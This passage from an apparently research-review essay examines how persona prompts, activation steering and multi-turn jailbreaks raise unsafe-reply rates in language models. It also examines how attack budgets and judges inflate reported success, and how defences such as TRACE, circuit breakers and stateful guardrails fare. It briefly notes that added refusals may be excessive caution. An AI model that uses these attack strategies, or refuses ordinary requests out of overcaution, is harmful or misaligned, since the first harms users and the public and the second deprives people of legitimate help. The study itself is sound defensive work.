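In another of their results, a persona with low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism lowered GPT-4.1's score on commonsense ethics by 26.4 points, but its general knowledge score by less than 3. This is good evidence that a persona can change answers about ethics without a general loss of accuracy, but it does not show that the model would help with a harmful request.

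In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 25 personas through system prompts and made about 380 harmful requests without a jailbreak. The ranking of personas by risk was similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.96. Low conscientiousness ranked near the top, with unsafe replies in 35% to 47% of cases. For Llama-3.1-8B the figure was 41.4%, compared with 3.3% without a persona.

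Park and colleagues, by contrast, got no harmful answers from the same model without an attack. Both results can be right, because Park and colleagues tested only the high end of each trait and so had no careless or callous persona. They also counted only replies with the highest harm rating, whereas Li and colleagues counted every reply that a safety classifier labelled unsafe, including replies on topics such as medical and financial advice.

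The agreement between models also depended on how Li and colleagues produced the trait. When they used a prompt to give Llama-3.1-8B a persona high in conscientiousness and agreeableness, 3.8% of its replies were unsafe. When they produced the same persona by steering the model's activations, the rate was 81.8%, the highest of any persona. In this model, the direction for conscientiousness points partly away from refusal. Gemma-3-27B showed no such reversal, and its rates under steering ranged only from 9.5% to 11.7% across personas.

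So a prompt that asks a model to be careless is a fairly reliable warning sign when the request is plain, but a trait's name does not predict how a model will respond to an optimised attack. The model can matter more than the persona. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examined refusals of harmless requests and found that the model was the strongest predictor of refusal.

### A system prompt in place of a conversation

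Park and colleagues tested seven non-reasoning models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024. In the vanilla state, LAA succeeded at least 88% of the time against five of them, which left little room for a persona to raise the success rate. Li and colleagues tested two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models with persona prompts and still got unsafe replies in 15% to 18% of cases, so reasoning alone does not remove the risk. Neither study tested a current frontier model under a persona.

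A system prompt is also an imperfect substitute for conversation history, as in Lu and colleagues' experiments with role prompts. Its effect can fade, as the sarcastic persona did in two of the three models Reani and colleagues tested, so a success rate measured right after the prompt might not apply at turn 50.

Earlier exchanges may even protect a model. When Li and colleagues added five harmless example dialogues to each persona prompt, the average rate of unsafe replies fell from 17.3% to 5.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 31.6% to 2.8% in Gemma-3-27B. In the smaller of two Qwen models, it fell only from 25.2% to 22.5%. The dialogues were written examples, though, so the model had not produced the replies in them itself.

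Park and colleagues measured one reply per attack and did not compare earlier and later turns, so their results are not evidence of drift. The experiment proposed earlier, which compares replies after a real conversation with replies after filler, could use a fixed attack instead of the plain harmful request. If the attack succeeds 14% of the time after filler, about 240 conversations in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 24% after a real conversation.

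## Multi-turn and single-turn attacks compared

The tests with persona prompts kept an attack's text fixed and changed the model's state. In a multi-turn attack both can change, because every message adds to the context and the attacker can adapt each one to the model's last reply. Multi-turn attacks usually succeed more often than single-turn ones, but the measured gap ranges from about 3 percentage points to more than 60, and for a few models single-turn attacks succeed more often. Much of this variation comes from how researchers set up the comparison.

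### How large the gap is

In 2024, researchers mostly tested defences against single-turn attacks. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), expert testers attacked four defences over multiple turns, through a chat interface like the one ordinary users have. According to a summary in *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025), they succeeded with more than 70% of requests from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, while strong defences kept the success rate of automated single-turn attacks below 10%. The attackers also differed, since human experts carried out the multi-turn attacks and the six single-turn attacks were automated, so an expert limited to one message might also have beaten the defences.

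*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks of different lengths without human testers. Its main test set has 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful requests. A smaller test compared the original single message for each of 50 new requests with scripted conversations of two lengths. The table gives success rates in percent, with one try per script.

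| Model | One message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 |

The gains over a single message range from 3 to 13 percentage points, but more turns did not always help, as Llama's rate fell from 20.8% to 14.8% in the longer conversations. These differences are also uncertain. A rate of 8% is four requests out of 50, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 19%, and only one of the four multi-turn rates for Llama and Qwen lies outside it. The longer scripts were also less similar in meaning to the original requests, so some of their successes may be answers to a slightly different question.

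On the main test set, the gap was much larger and grew with the number of turns. In the five harm categories where single-turn attacks did worst, six-turn scripts raised the success rate by up to 44.8 points. However, Song and colleagues kept scripts for this set largely because they already worked on several open models, while the single-turn attacks came from a separate generator, apparently without a similar filter. Picking the categories with the lowest single-turn rates also exaggerates the gap, since some of those rates will be low by chance. The 50 new requests avoid both problems, which may be why their gap is smaller.

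The largest comparison of commercial models comes from Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so has an interest in showing that models need protection. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single-turn attacks and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The rate rose from 2.19% in single-turn attacks to 11.16% in multi-turn attacks for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. Multi-turn rates for the Claude models ranged from 11.16% to 16.20%, according to Cisco's summary of the report.

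All three Amazon models showed the opposite pattern. Nova Lite's multi-turn rate was 34.74 points lower than its single-turn rate. Extra turns alone seem unlikely to make a model so much safer, so the gap more likely reflects other differences between the tests. The single-turn test sent 2,006 prompts to each model, many of which used a disguise such as impersonation or paraphrase, while the multi-turn test used a separate set of strategies. A model especially vulnerable to those disguises could do worse on the single-turn test regardless of the number of turns. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative rather than causal, and the Amazon results are a good reason not to attribute the differences in rates to the number of turns alone.

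The multi-turn rates are also less precise than one would expect from the number of attacks. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks on average, from only about 97 conversations. If attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the 95% margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 is closer to 6 points than to 3. A margin that wide is still much smaller than the 55-point rise in Gemini 3 Pro's rate, but it makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

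Switching on reasoning made almost as much difference as the number of turns, lowering Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47%. The tests ran on models without the filters and system prompts that a finished product might add, so users of such products may face different risks.

### More tries

A multi-turn attack might do better than a single-turn one for at least four reasons. The attacker gets more tries, can learn from refusals, and can spread the harmful intent over several messages so that no single message reveals it. The fourth reason, and the only one of these that involves drift, is that the earlier turns may change the model's state so that it answers a request it would otherwise refuse.

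The effect of extra tries is the easiest to calculate. Suppose that a single-turn attack succeeds 20% of the time and a five-turn attack succeeds 60% of the time. The longer attack looks three times as effective. But with the formula for repeated tries given earlier, five independent single-turn tries succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 = 1 - 0.328 = 0.672 .$$

An attacker would therefore do slightly better by sending the single-turn attack in five fresh conversations. In this example the conversation itself contributes nothing.

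The same calculation applies to Cisco's results. If every prompt had the same chance of success, about five independent single-turn tries would match the multi-turn success rate for Claude Opus 4.5, seven for Gemini 3 Pro and ten for GPT-5.4. Real prompts differ in difficulty, so the true numbers would be higher. But even a rise from 2.74% to 24.68% doesn't prove that a conversation weakens a model's safeguards.

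The raw gap between multi-turn and single-turn success rates can be misleading. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to represent harmful text differently and so blocks it from producing such text. Automated multi-turn attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time, but each could use up to ten turns and ten further retries. In earlier tests by the developers of circuit breakers, single-turn attacks had succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. At that rate, 20 independent tries would produce at least one success about 54% of the time. The close match is a coincidence, because the two figures come from separate experiments and the tries within an attack are not independent, but the number of tries alone could still produce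 a gap this large.

Measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. Song and colleagues ran each scripted conversation up to ten times. For an older set of scripts called RedQueen, the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 7.0% with one try to 21.2% with five and 33.6% with ten. Ten independent tries would have given 52% if every script had the same 7.0% chance each time, so the scripts probably differ widely in how often they work.

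### What happens when budget and judge are fixed

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (*MT-JailBench*, 2026) measured how much the number of tries and the choice of judge affect reported results. They tested five published multi-turn methods on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench against GPT-5, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models. They first ran each method roughly as its developers had intended, with up to 50 messages to the target. They then gave all five the same limited budget of at most ten messages in total, three retries per turn and no restarts. In a separate comparison, they counted an attack as successful only if three different judges agreed.

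The table shows the success rates against GPT-5, in percent. The last column combines the limited budget with the agreement of all three judges.

| Method | Original budget and judge | Limited budget | Three judges agree | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| FITD | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| XTeaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
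| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

In the original settings, the best and worst methods were 57 points apart. With budget and judge fixed, the gap fell to less than 18 points. Crescendo rose from last place to second overall, and came first on GPT-4o and both Llama models. CoA had depended heavily on a large budget, and FITD mainly on a lenient judge.

The rates in the strictest column may be too low, because if each judge independently missed 10% of real successes, all three would agree on only 73% of them. But such errors could not explain FITD's drop from 71.1% to 12.0% unless the other two judges are very inaccurate. Judges differ by an even larger factor in *MultiBreak*, where an older set of scripts called CoSafe succeeded against GPT-5 0.6% of the time according to one judge and 51.9% according to another. Using different judges for multi-turn and single-turn attacks could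 therefore create a large gap between their measured success rates, even if the attacks were equally effective.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of repeating an attack. One used a different prepared strategy for each run, and the other reused a single strategy and relied on random variation in how a language model worded the messages. With enough runs, the two reached similar success rates. Much of the benefit of an elaborate attack may therefore come from repetition, although the single strategy was already strong.

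More tries can't be the whole explanation, because Crescendo did about as well with the smaller number of tries as with the larger. But the experiment compared only multi-turn methods, so it can't show how much of the gap between them and single-turn attacks would remain if both had the same number of tries.

### Feedback, scattered intent and the model's state

Multi-turn attacks seem to work better when they adapt to the model's replies. In *MT-JailBench*, the two methods that did best under equal conditions write each message after seeing the model's earlier replies, while the other three plan their messages in advance. Against GPT-4o, the two adaptive methods succeeded with 67.3% and 59.8% of requests, and the others with 17.6% to 44.7%. The methods also differ in other ways, so adapting may not explain the whole gap. When the researchers swapped one component at a time, the way a method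 wrote its messages mattered most. The way it revised a message after a failed attempt mattered less, which suggests that adapting to the model's replies in general is more useful than reacting to refusals in particular.

Multi-turn attacks don't require feedback from the model, however. The scripts in *MultiBreak* are fixed in advance, so the user's next message is the same whether the model refuses or complies. Their advantage over single messages, whatever its true size, can't come from the attacker adapting to the model's replies.

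Scattered intent is harder to separate from a change in the model's state. In both cases, a model complies at the end of a conversation after refusing the plain request at the start. If the intent was scattered, the model's safeguards are intact but failed to detect the harmful goal, so it might still refuse if the final message stated that goal openly. A model whose state had changed would be more likely to answer even the open request. The experiment proposed earlier, which puts the same plain request after a real conversation and after filler, could therefore distinguish the two explanations.

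The closest evidence comes from Simhi and colleagues, who kept the question fixed and found refusal rates 5 to 17 percentage points lower when the previous reply was an answer than when it was a refusal. The previous reply can therefore affect refusals even when the next request is not disguised. The effect is modest compared with the largest gaps between multi-turn and single-turn attacks, but it came from a single earlier exchange, and a longer conversation might have a larger effect.

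Splitting an attack into turns may matter little. Ha and colleagues found that multi-turn attacks can remain effective when rewritten as one message. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave Llama a whole attack conversation, including the model's earlier replies, as a single user message, and the attack generally still worked. At least in these tests, the model didn't need to have produced the earlier replies itself, as long as the text was in its context. This weakens the idea that a model's own concessions gradually make it more likely to comply, though text that looks like earlier concessions could still influence it.

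### The same harmful reply after more and more context

Bullwinkel and colleagues also studied how a model internally represents a harmful reply. For each of five successful multi-turn attacks, they kept the final reply the same and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model processed. With $k = 1$, the context contained only the last user message and the reply. With $k = 2$, it also contained the previous exchange, and so on up to the full conversation.

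To interpret the activations, they trained a probe, a small neural network that classifies each token as harmful or harmless. Its training data were activations from 4,800 single-turn exchanges, half harmful and half not. If $h_j^{(k)}$ is the activation at token $j$ of the final reply $r$, which has $|r|$ tokens, and $g$ is the probe, the share of the reply that the probe classifies as harmful is

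$$H(k) = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{j=1}^{|r|} \mathbf{1}\big[\,g(h_j^{(k)}) = \text{harmful}\,\big].$$

The share of the reply that the probe classified as harmful tended to fall as $k$ increased, both in the ordinary Llama model and the one with circuit breakers. The sharpest drop was usually between $k = 1$ and $k = 2$. With the full conversation in the context, the probe classified most of the reply as harmless, although the reply itself was unchanged. When the researchers replaced the conversation with an explicit statement of the harmful goal, the activations moved back towards those of the harmful examples.

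This could explain why circuit breakers stopped so few multi-turn attacks. The defence responds to activations like those that harmful single-turn text produces, and the same text no longer produces them after a long, harmless-looking conversation. The explanation also fits the results from presenting the conversation as a single message, which produced nearly the same activations as the original format.

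A simpler possibility is that a long context of any kind makes the probe less accurate, because it learned from single-turn exchanges. The probe was more than 99% accurate on single-turn text, but it could still fail on conversations. Repeating the test with the earlier turns replaced by unrelated conversation of equal length would show whether the content of the attack is responsible. The very steep drop at $k = 2$ may also occur because a final message often makes little sense without the one before it.

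The sample is also small. All five attacks had succeeded, so there are no failed ones for comparison, and both models are versions of Llama 3 8B. The results are good evidence that context changes how these models represent a harmful reply, but weaker evidence that this change causes them to write it, because the researchers measured the activations without altering them.

The change may not be gradual, either. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the model's activations moved steadily away from those related to refusal over several turns, but also jumped suddenly when the context assigned the model a role.

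These measurements concern harm and refusal, either of which can change without a change of persona. Repeating multi-turn and single-turn attacks with Lu and colleagues' activation capping would help show whether a persona shift contributes to the gap.

### Training a model to resist longer attacks

Training a model on examples of multi-turn attacks may protect it only against the strategies in those examples. In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to protect models against multi-turn attacks using only single-turn training data. Each training example has a harmful request, a safe reply and a harmful reply. The method raises the probability of the safe reply and lowers that of the harmful one, giving some tokens more weight than others.

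To find the tokens that matter for refusing, TRACE compares the original model with a copy whose refusal direction has been removed. For token $j$ of the safe reply, $r_j$ is the log-probability that the original model gives the token minus the log-probability that the copy gives it. A high value means that the token depends on the model's ability to refuse. TRACE then adds the values of later tokens, with less weight the further away they are:

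$$G_j = r_j + \lambda\, G_{j+1}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda < 1 .$$

Suppose a reply consists of "I" and "cannot", with $r$ values of 0.5 and 2, and $\lambda = 0.9$. The second token has $G = 2$, and the first has $G = 0.5 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.3$. The first token now counts for more than the second because it begins a refusal, even though "I" alone is weak evidence that a refusal will follow. For harmful replies, the method selects a few positions and lowers the probability of the tokens there and of their likely substitutes.

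The researchers tested TRACE on five open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters against seven multi-turn attacks. Attacks had the lowest success rate under TRACE in all 35 combinations of model and attack, averaging 28.98%, compared with 52.81% for earlier training methods. Scores on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by at most 1.23 points. Neither test measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, so some of the added safety could come from excessive caution.

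Li and colleagues also derived a condition under which single-turn training should carry over to conversations. Let $R$ be the expected number of unsafe replies over a conversation after training. Then

$$R \;\le\; \big[\,1 - \rho\,(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta})\,\big]\,B + L .$$

Here $B$ is the total probability that the untrained model would give to unsafe tokens at the risky points of the conversation, and $\rho$ is the share of this risk that matches something in the training data. $\Delta$ measures how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens in the matching examples, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much the risk can differ between an example and the real conversation. $L$ is any new risk that training adds elsewhere.

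With $\rho = 0.8$, $\Delta = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the bracket is $1 - 0.8\,(1 - e^{-2}) \approx 0.31$, so the limit is about 31% of $B$ plus any new risk. If conversations differ more from the training examples, so that $\varepsilon = 1.5$, the bracket equals 1 and the formula guarantees no reduction. The main assumption is therefore that a request carries similar risk whether it arrives alone or at the end of a conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, since they found that the model's internal representation of the same harmful reply was very different after several turns.

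The guaranteed limit can also be too high to be useful, because $B$ adds up the risk over many tokens and can exceed the number of replies. $B$ describes how the untrained model would behave in conversations with the trained one, so a smaller value doesn't prove that the trained model is safer than the original was in its own conversations.

Even a good defence can become likely to fail over a long conversation if a small risk remains at every turn. If the chance of an unsafe reply never falls below 2% per turn, the chance of at least one in 50 turns is at least 63%. This holds even if the turns are not independent, as long as the 2% minimum applies after every conversation history with no unsafe reply so far.

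Other defences leave a similar amount of risk. On *MultiBreak*, X-Boundary, a defence built for multi-turn attacks, reduced the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 62.1% to 18.1%. Another, NBF-LLM, reduced it to 24.0%, and lowered GPT-4.1-mini's rate from 71.0% to 19.4%. Both worked better against requests about hacking, fraud and weapons than against requests for risky medical, legal or financial advice.

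### Guardrails that follow the whole session

A guardrail is a separate program that checks messages and replies for signs of harm. If it checks each exchange separately, it can miss a conversation that is harmful as a whole even though every message looks acceptable. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) built a guardrail that updates a risk score after every turn.

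It combines three signals. $S_1$ measures how far the conversation has moved from the user's first stated purpose. $S_2$ tracks how much sensitive information has accumulated, and $S_3$ rises when the model refuses less often than it did earlier. In the simplest version, the score at turn $t$ is a weighted average,

$$\text{risk}(t) = \alpha S_1(t) + \beta S_2(t) + \gamma S_3(t), \qquad \alpha + \beta + \gamma = 1,$$

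after rescaling the first and third signals to lie between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, the system can show a warning, log the conversation or apply stricter rules.

The researchers tested this on artificial eight-turn conversations, pairing harmful ones with harmless ones on the same topics. The weighted average had an AUROC of only about 0.60, where guessing would give 0.50. Ordinary conversations also change direction, so a change of purpose is a weak sign of danger. The second signal sometimes rated harmless conversations as more dangerous than harmful ones. The harmless conversations about personal information mentioned real historical figures such as Marie Curie, and the software recognised those names more often than the invented ones in the harmful conversations.

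A small neural network trained on the same kinds of signals did much better. Although it was trained only on artificial conversations, its AUROC was 0.919 on a set with 750 attack conversations written by people and 222 harmless ones. Of two existing guardrails that read the full transcript, Qwen3Guard reached 0.997 on this set, while Llama Guard 3 reached only 0.695 despite being almost perfect on the artificial conversations. Qwen3Guard was clearly better at detection, but Mishra and colleagues see their network as a practical compromise because it scores each turn as it happens.

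Part of both high scores may come from how the researchers assembled the set. The attacks came from one collection, CoSafe, and the harmless conversations from another, ShareGPT, so a guardrail could separate them by style or subject without detecting risk. It could not separate them by number of messages, because every conversation in the set has three user messages. But in the version of CoSafe that the researchers used for a separate check, every gradual attack has three user messages and every conversation in the comparison group has one, so a program that only counted messages would get a perfect score.

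A guardrail with a high AUROC can also raise far too many false alarms, because most real conversations are harmless. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and a guardrail catches 90% of attacks but also flags 5% of harmless conversations. Out of 1,000 conversations, it would catch 0.9 attacks on average and wrongly flag about 50 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, it would have to flag no more than about 0.09% of harmless conversations. A test with 222 harmless conversations is much too small to measure such a low rate. Even if the guardrail flagged none of them, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 1.3%.
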